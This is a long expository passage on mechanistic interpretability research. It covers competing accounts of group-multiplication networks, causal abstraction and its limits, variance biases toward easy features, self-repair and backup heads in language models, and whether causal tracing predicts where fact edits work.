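- A change of basis recovered the matrices ρ(xy) from the hidden activations almost exactly.
- Removing the directions for the standard matrices of xy raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing those for x and y separately had no effect.

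Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks from different random starts. All the networks seemed to follow the same general algorithm, but they differed in which representations they used and how many. The researchers call this weak universality. Studying one network is therefore not enough to predict which representations another will use.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 128 networks and reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to most hidden units was almost constant within cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move item 5 to place 1.

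Consider a unit that tests whether xy belongs to this set. Permutation y moves item 5 to some place m, and permutation x moves whatever is in some place m′ to place 1. The combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1 exactly when m = m′. In the example that Stander and colleagues give, the unit assigns the values v = 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5 and computes

max(0, v(m′) − v(m)).

If m and m′ are both 2, the two contributions cancel and the unit outputs 0. If m is 2 and m′ is 1, it outputs 2, which shows that xy does not move item 5 to place 1. But if m is 2 and m′ is 4, the difference is −4, and the ReLU again outputs 0. A partner unit with the signs reversed would output 4 in this case. The two units' outputs add up to |v(m′) − v(m)|, which is 0 only if the places match. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of item and place, the output layer can find the right permutation by lowering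 the logits of those that the tests exclude.

### Why the same evidence fits both accounts

For the standard representation, counting shared cosets gives the same logits as multiplying matrices, up to a constant. The trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) equals the number of items that xy and z move to the same place, minus 1, and each of these items corresponds to a coset that contains both xy and z. The fit to the logits is therefore not evidence for one algorithm over the other.

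The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues recovered from the activations do not show which algorithm the network uses either. The 5 × 5 table for xy is itself a list of the cosets that contain xy. However a network computes these memberships, a change of basis can turn them into ρ(xy). Removing the corresponding directions also removes the coset information, so it should hurt the network's performance under either account.

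Stander and colleagues therefore looked for predictions specific to cosets. When they replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, which lets each unit also perform its partner's computation, the networks kept 100% accuracy and their average loss fell to almost zero. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing the signs of both contributions had no effect. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

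These interventions are better at ruling out an account than at confirming one. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the effects were in the same direction as before.

### A third account

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier accounts describe individual units correctly but do not explain how the units work together. Their own account uses ρ-sets. Multiplying the vectors in a ρ-set by any matrix of the representation ρ only rearranges them. For the standard representation, such a set contains five evenly spaced vectors b₁ to b₅ in four dimensions, one for each place.

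Each unit then works as in the coset example, with v(m) = a·b_m for some vector a. The new claim is that the network has a unit for each of the 25 combinations of item and place, and that all 25 share the same a. The units therefore assign the same five values to the places, which the coset account does not require.

The shared values explain why the network can do without partner units. Apart from a constant, the logit of candidate z is

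−Σᵢ max(0, v(x⁻¹z(i)) − v(y(i))).

Here y(i) is the place to which y moves item i, and x⁻¹z(i) is the place from which x would move the item to its position in z. For the correct answer, the two places are the same for every item, so the logit is 0. For any other candidate, the places differ for some items. The five differences in v add to zero because each set of places contains 1 to 5 exactly once. If the five values of v are distinct, at least one difference must be positive, which makes the logit negative.

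This account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation and its product with the sign both have 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, and the smallest for the product has ten. The standard representation therefore needs 25 units, while the product needs 100, nearly the whole hidden layer of the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely.

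### Testing an account by proving accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A good account should make a shorter proof possible. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
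2. Calculate a minimum for the lead of the correct answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a maximum for the error that comes from replacing the real network with the idealised one.
4. Count the inputs for which the minimum lead is larger than the maximum error. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

The ρ-set account shortens the second step considerably. Under this account, a logit depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the lead is the same for every pair of inputs and a single run is enough to find it. Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, with these results:

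| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for ρ-sets combines two very different groups of networks. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. It was at least 95% for 45 networks.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% did not fit the ρ-set account. In some, the vector a varied between units, and in others, some of the required combinations were missing. Networks in which a varied also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Among the networks with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

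A guarantee of zero does not prove that an account is wrong. The coset account does not specify which values a unit gives to the different cosets, so the proof has to allow for the worst case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. All 100 networks showed the patterns in individual units that the matrix and coset accounts describe, but those patterns alone were not enough to prove that the networks would give the right answers.

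All 100 networks composed permutations perfectly, so their accuracy gave no hint that only about half of them fitted the new account.

### When two descriptions count as the same algorithm

To decide whether these accounts describe different algorithms, we need a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Many researchers use causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the network to match interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat an algorithm as a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. A map τ translates states of the network into values of these variables, and a map ω translates interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if

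τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention that the maps cover. In practice, researchers patch in the activations that supposedly hold a variable from another run, make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the outputs agree. The share of agreements is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Variables rarely correspond to separate groups of units, so researchers usually transform the activations before dividing them into parts. The result depends on which transformations they allow.

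Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two circuits that have four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄. Both check whether the first pair of inputs matches if and only if the second pair does:

| | First variable | Second variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise circuit | B₁: does A₁ equal A₂? | B₂: does A₃ equal A₄? | Does B₁ equal B₂? |
| Direct circuit | D₁: does A₁ equal A₂? | D₂: the final answer, from all four inputs | Copy of D₂ |

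Whether the direct circuit implements the stepwise algorithm depends on what we count as an intervention. Changing D₁ has no effect on the direct circuit's output, which suggests that it uses a different algorithm. But we can translate every state of the direct circuit into a state of the stepwise one and back if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. To set B₁ to 1, we fix D₁ at 1 and replace the rule for D₂ with "does A₃ equal A₄?". If we accept this as an intervention on B₁, the direct circuit implements the stepwise algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use the example to ask which translations a definition should permit.

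### What unrestricted maps can fit

Without any restriction on the maps, almost every algorithm fits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer's activations still identify the input.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
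- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The theorem covers only interventions with values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally use. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can assign to them whatever values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map thus makes the network appear to implement the algorithm.

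Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be learned from data. They used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a complex nonlinear map, the interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. The maps also fitted small trained models that could not do the task.

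With a linear map, accuracy approached 100% only in the fully trained model and rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This makes linear maps look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

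Testing the maps on new inputs is a useful check. When Sutter and colleagues tried the nonlinear maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and a map that has memorised particular names provides little evidence about how the model works.

With unrestricted maps, a network that solves modular addition could count as implementing both the Clock and the Pizza. The tests that Zhong and colleagues used can separate the two because they involve no adjustable map. They measure how the network's own logits respond to its embeddings, and the two algorithms produce different results, even though McCracken and colleagues can describe both with a single scheme.

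In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they create variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour. Two networks probably share an algorithm if one network's activations are at least as similar to the other's as to those of its own variants.

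The method was tested on transformers built by hand to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for pairs of networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

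The score still relies on the similarity of activations, which auxiliary units can change without affecting the output. Comparing many variants reduces the effect of any one network's auxiliary units, but only if the variants cover enough of the ways to implement the algorithm. For trained language models, Sun and Toneva also had to know which components to leave unchanged. They took these from earlier studies of the same models for a task of completing a sentence with the right name, and identified them themselves for a task about parts of speech.

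## Easy and hard features: why the largest signals need not matter most

In two-layer networks, units that contribute nothing to the output can dominate a similarity matrix. Even among signals that the output depends on, the largest need not be the most important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several features of the same input, with a separate output for each.

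In their simplest experiment, the input is a list of bits. The easy feature is the value of a single bit, A. The hard feature is the parity of four other bits, (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Parity is hard because flipping any one of the four bits changes it, so no three of them give any information about the parity. The remaining bits are noise that the network must learn to ignore.

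The networks had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units. The two features were statistically independent and equally common, and the trained networks output both without error on new inputs. Both features also had the same role in the last hidden layer, since a single linear readout turned each into an answer.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in this layer's activations each feature explained. They used the R² of linear prediction, but predicted the activations from the feature's value instead of from another network. A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the feature from the activations, and can succeed with a very weak signal if there is little noise. R² here is high only if the feature explains much of the total variance in the activations.

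Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Even the units that responded to the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

The networks nevertheless used both signals. Lampinen and colleagues steered the network along the difference between its predicted activations with a feature present and with it absent. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input. Its answer about the other feature stayed the same unless they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller push because that feature's two states were closer together.

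### Complexity, learning order and position

Easy features explain more of the variance in a network's activations than hard ones, partly because networks tend to learn them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still explained more variance. When the networks learned both together, the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were improving fastest on the hard one.

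Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, as the two families of exclusive-or networks do, and each way needs different intermediate results. A regression on the final answer can miss these. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with all 16 patterns of W, X, Y and Z, so that it could capture any function of these four bits. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared and sometimes slightly reversed when the network had learned the hard feature first.

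Neither reason concerns how much the output depends on a feature. If training had minimised the combined norm of the last hidden activations and readout weights, two equally common binary features with equally large output scores would have the same variance. The gap therefore suggests that ordinary training can stop far from the minimum-norm solutions that make activations task-specific.

Several other properties of the data and the task affected the variance:

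- Prevalence: features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this is arithmetic. If the two states are equally far apart, the rarer feature has only 36% of the variance (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5).
- Output position: transformers that classified parts of a letter string one after another gave more variance to the features they reported earlier. This appeared just before the output, but hardly at all in the encoder, the part that processes the input.
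- Number of possible answers: in transformers trained on English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was plural.

The easier feature does not always produce the larger signal. Image classifiers without shortcut connections between layers favoured colour over shape, as expected, since they learned colour fastest. ResNets, which have these connections, also learned colour fastest but favoured shape. In the simple networks, randomly switching off units during training could reverse the final gap, depending on the optimiser. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias just by giving more weight to hard features.

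### An example with a hundredfold difference

A network with two hidden units shows how such a gap affects the usual analyses. Let e and d be independent signals, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The hidden activations are h = (10e, d), and the output is 0.1h₁ + h₂ = e + d. The first unit has variance 100 and the second has variance 1, but they contribute equally to the output. Setting either unit to zero makes the output wrong by 1 on every input.

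Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance. Here the first component is h₁, which holds 99% of the variance. A researcher who kept only this component would lose d entirely.

The table compares this network with three others. The similarity matrices cover the four combinations of e and d, and the correlations use all 16 entries.

| Other network | Its activations | Its output | Correlation of similarity matrices | R² for predicting the first network from it |
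|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes only e | 10e | e | 0.99995 | 0.99 |
| Computes only d | d | d | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Same function, scales swapped | (e, 10d) | e + d | 0.02 | 1 |

The similarity matrices suggest that the first network works like the one that computes only e, and not like the one that computes the same function as the first. Linear prediction correctly matches the two networks with the same function, but it also gives a score of 0.99 to a network with no information about d, and with noisy recordings nobody would notice the missing 1%.

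These methods gave misleading results on the trained networks in much the same way. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, a network still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness because their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations. In the example, an autoencoder that left out d would lose only 1% of the variance.

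In similarity matrices, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Hermann and Lampinen had already found this pattern in *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), and also found that trained models looked more like an untrained model than like models trained on a different task.

Networks trained only on hard features were not particularly similar even to others trained on the same features. In some comparisons, they were more similar to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs. Differences in scale cannot fully explain this, because the networks trained only on hard features were not trained to output an easy one. A more likely reason is that a hard feature can be computed in many ways.

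This matters for comparisons between models and brains. Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to reach. But if people compute some features in incompatible ways, part of the unpredicted activity is signal, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing those features. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of language comprehension in which people shared a few dimensions of brain activity, but most of the explainable variance within each person lay outside those dimensions. It is unclear whether brains favour easy features as these networks do, since brains learn by different rules and have to save energy.

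Variance is still informative about robustness. In the two-unit example, equal noise in both hidden units adds a hundred times more variance to the output through h₂ than through h₁. Variance can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

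### Quiet units with large effects

A single unit's activity can be just as misleading about its importance. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) compared units' activity with the effects of removing them. The network had 36 recurrently connected units and was trained to continue a chaotic time series. The connections between units were random and fixed, and training changed only the readout.

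Removing one unit at a time can miss the contributions of units that back each other up, like the two sides of the mouse premotor area. Fakhar and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It adds the units one by one and averages each unit's effect over all possible orders:

γᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

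Here S is the set of units added before unit i, and v is the output they produce. Suppose an output is 1 whenever at least one of two units is present. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 1/2. Thirty-six units have too many possible orders to try them all, so Fakhar and colleagues sampled some. They calculated each unit's contribution at every time step, and the units' contributions add up to the network's output.

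One unit was almost inactive, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but contributed heavily to the output. Activity and contribution rose and fell together in some units, moved in opposite directions in others, and were unrelated in still others.

The readout weights explain part of this, because a large weight can turn a small fluctuation into a large effect. The activity of the unit with the largest weight varied little, but its contribution varied a lot. The unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern. This held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. The weights don't explain everything, because removing a unit from a recurrent network also changes how the other units behave.

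Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after each lesion to keep the network stable. A unit's contribution therefore partly reflects how well the others can replace it after retraining, though they report that this did not affect the overall pattern. Their networks were small, so the result does not show how often a unit's activity and contribution differ in larger ones.

Later methods apply the same idea to more complex outputs and to groups of units. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the Shapley analysis to outputs such as images, where each unit's contribution is itself an image. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looks for groups of units whose contributions combine to produce an output.

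### Computing on encrypted values

In all these cases, the signals are small but readable. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can also compute with values that aren't in a readable form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and only someone with the key can read the result.

A simplified version of a scheme by Marten van Dijk and colleagues shows how this is possible. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit m, choose a random whole number q and a small random whole number r, and compute

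c = 101q + 2r + m.

The decrypted bit is 1 if dividing c by 101 leaves an odd remainder, and 0 if it leaves an even one. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 encrypts to 714. With q = 12 and r = 2, it encrypts to 1,217. The sum of these ciphertexts is 1,931, which leaves a remainder of 12 and decrypts to 0, the parity of the two bits. Their product is 868,938, which leaves a remainder of 35 and decrypts to 1, the logical AND of the two bits.

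Adding the encryptions of W, X, Y and Z therefore gives an encryption of the hard feature, as long as the remainders stay small enough. Practical schemes need much larger numbers and a way to limit the growth of the remainders. The intermediate values can look random to anyone without the key, because the same bit has many encryptions.

Sharma and colleagues could decode information from their bracket models, but removing it had little effect at the locations they tested. With encryption, by contrast, the system uses information that a standard probe cannot decode. An intervention might still show that the encrypted value matters. For example, adding 1 to 714 changes the remainder from 7 to 8, which flips the encrypted bit. The decrypted result would change, but a researcher would not learn from this what the number stood for.

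Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that trained networks work this way. They suggest that the need to compute efficiently may be one reason networks and brains tend to use simpler formats. The example still shows that a failed probe cannot prove that a system lacks a piece of information.

### Recovering a weak signal

With suitable methods, the hard feature's 5% of the variance was enough for an accurate readout and a precise intervention. But Lampinen and colleagues could build both only because they knew which feature to look for. With 32 input bits, there are 35,960 possible groups of four, and a nearly correct guess may not help, because the parity of W, X and Y is statistically independent of the parity of all four bits.

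Giving every direction in the activations equal weight would avoid this guesswork and restore d in the two-unit example, but in the trained network it would also amplify directions that have no effect on the output. That network has 64 units in its last hidden layer and only two outputs, so at most two directions in that layer can affect the output, and equal weighting would amplify up to 62 others. The readout weights would identify the directions that matter, but neuroscientists rarely have them.

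Interventions can test a candidate signal, but researchers usually find their candidates with methods that favour large signals. A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Setting h₁ to 100 in the two-unit example makes the output 10 + d, which is positive whatever d is. A researcher who recorded only the sign would conclude that d had no effect.

Researchers can lesion units systematically without naming a feature in advance, but they need access to all the units, a precise definition of the output and a great many runs. The lesions show how much a unit contributes, but not what it computes.

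Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known signals explain. In the parity network, the easy feature leaves one of the two outputs unexplained, so a researcher would know to keep looking. Nobody has a complete description of an animal's behaviour, so researchers could miss an important weak signal because no one has tested the behaviour that depends on it.

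## Locating behaviour in language models when parts compensate for one another

The effect of removing a component depends on what the other components do without it. Suppose two attention heads (parallel parts of a transformer's attention layer) each produce a signal of 4, and the model outputs the larger signal, max(h₁, h₂). Removing either head leaves the output at 4, so each head looks unnecessary. Removing both lowers the output to 0. If the model outputs the smaller signal instead, min(h₁, h₂), removing either head lowers the output from 4 to 0. The two separate effects then add up to 8, twice the original output.

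Let f(a, b) be the output, where a is 1 if head 1 is intact and 0 if researchers have removed it, and b does the same for head 2. The interaction between the heads is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

For max this is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, and for min it is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +4. The interaction is zero when the heads' effects simply add up, negative when the heads can replace each other, and positive when they need each other. It also equals the cost of removing head 1 while head 2 works, minus the gain from restoring head 1 while head 2 is missing. Researchers use both removal and restoration to locate behaviour, and here the two tests give opposite answers:

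| Output | Cost of removing one head | Gain from restoring one head after removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(h₁, h₂) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| min(h₁, h₂) | 4 | 0 | +4 |

The Shapley value gives each head 2 in both cases, so it does not show how the heads depend on each other.

The effect of removing a head can also change from prompt to prompt. If head 2 is inactive on a prompt (h₂ = 0), removing head 1 lowers the output by 4 under max and by 0 under min, although head 1's own activation is still 4. If head 2 is inactive on half of the prompts, removing head 1 lowers the output by an average of 2 under either rule, although the drop on any single prompt is either 0 or 4.

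### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case of heads that replace each other comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

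Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a chain of heads with different roles. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To remove a head, they replaced its activations with their average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps the information about grammatical structure but removes the information about which name is repeated.

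Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads, called backup name movers, made up for the loss. These heads were already active in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names and copied both, one favoured "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the name movers and their backups interact. In their version of the experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so the interaction is negative, as it is for max.

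Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing a head grows after the name movers are removed. In the max example, removing head 2 has an effect of 0 while head 1 works and 4 once head 1 is removed. Removing an irrelevant head has an effect of 0 in both cases.

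Ranking heads by this growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal damaged performance by a similar amount. The ranking then identified the backups no better than chance, so the backups make up for the loss of the name movers specifically. Researchers must already know the main heads to use this method.

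Backups also make it harder to tell when a circuit, the set of components thought to produce a behaviour, is complete. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, which kept 87% of the logit difference when they removed all the other heads. A smaller circuit without the backups matched the intact model about as well, but it could not predict that the model would keep working without its name movers. They therefore added a stricter test, in which removing any set of heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. The 26-head circuit nearly passed this test for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found a set whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore describes the model's normal operation much better than it predicts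 the effects of removing heads.

### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted word while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. Later layers also lose the original output, so without compensation the total effect should usually be larger than the direct effect, but it was smaller in most layers and on most prompts.

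Two kinds of response explain the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they call the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, normally lower the logit of the predicted word. They lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the word was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

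The same ablation result means different things depending on which of these responses occurs. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, because no other component has replaced it. But if the logit falls by 0.3 because a backup component starts to contribute 0.7, the ablation greatly understates what the head does in the intact model. Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring what the later components contribute with and without the head.

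Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount differed greatly from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the lost direct effect, so the model predicted the correct word better without the head.

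### Proposed causes of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required.

Part of the effect is a by-product of normalisation. Before computing its final logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the factor to S′ and amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

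Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Losing the head costs 0.51, but the amplification adds 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21 even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat this figure as a rough guide.

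The size of this by-product depends on the ablation method. Setting one head's output to zero gave an S/S′ above 1 on every token examined. Replacing the output with the head's average gave an S/S′ above 1 on 98.75% of tokens, and replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so on 90.66%. In another test, zeroing a head in the last attention layer, where only normalisation could respond, sometimes raised the correct word's logit. However, normalisation does not account for the backup name movers, because they became easier to detect when Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed.

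Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. On a given token, a few neurons often did much of the repair, mostly by suppressing the correct word less than before. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a list of repairing neurons from one set of prompts may not apply to another.

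A broader explanation is that each layer of a transformer refines a running prediction by reducing the remaining error. Several heads could then do the same job, with the earliest usually leaving little error for the others to correct. In support of this, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and they also start copying names when researchers feed them the residual stream that the main name movers receive. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

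Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical directions). Layers further apart did not show this. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later, so the models learn it.

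The amount of correction depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other at a line break, but only 7.6 at the word "sustainability". When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also changes the next layer's correction. This pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads.

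### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in language models. The method tests which activations restore a model's answer after its input has been corrupted. In one example, the model receives "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the intact run into the noisy one, at one word and a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that restore most of the probability supposedly carry the fact.

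Meng and colleagues found that effects were strongest, on average, in early to middle MLP layers. They therefore designed ROME, which replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in one of these layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the default is layer 6. The edits usually work, but this may not confirm that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME at nine different layers to replace the true answer with a false one. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the correlation was −0.13, and at most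 other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. It was most informative when the editing task copied its design, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. Even then, always choosing an early to middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

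Hase and colleagues reply that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies where activations carry a fact while the model runs, and editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Suppose a model outputs h₁ + h₂, the sum of the outputs of two heads, with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 0. Removing or restoring either head shows that head 1 contributes the whole output. But an edit that makes head 2 produce −8 changes the output from 4 to −4, even though head 2 contributed nothing before.

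A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. The poor match between tracing and editing also does not show that causal tracing is wrong about the activations. Tracing was useful in practice because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered only simple facts in short English prompts and two models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, so the relation between tracing and editing could differ for other kinds of knowledge.

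### Do circuits stay the same across data and methods?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, but researchers now often use algorithms that score every connection between components and keep the most important ones. Testing each connection separately takes many runs, so edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between two inputs by the gradient of the output. This estimate can be wrong when parts compensate for one another. If the output is max(h₁, h₂) with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, the gradient for head 1 is 1, so EAP predicts that removing head 1 will lower the output by 4. The output actually falls by only 1, because it then equals h₂. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

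In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and argue that it should be reported with a measure of uncertainty. For the name task in GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact patching score of every connection on every input instead of approximating it. The scores still varied widely between inputs of the same kind, so better approximations alone would not make circuits stable.

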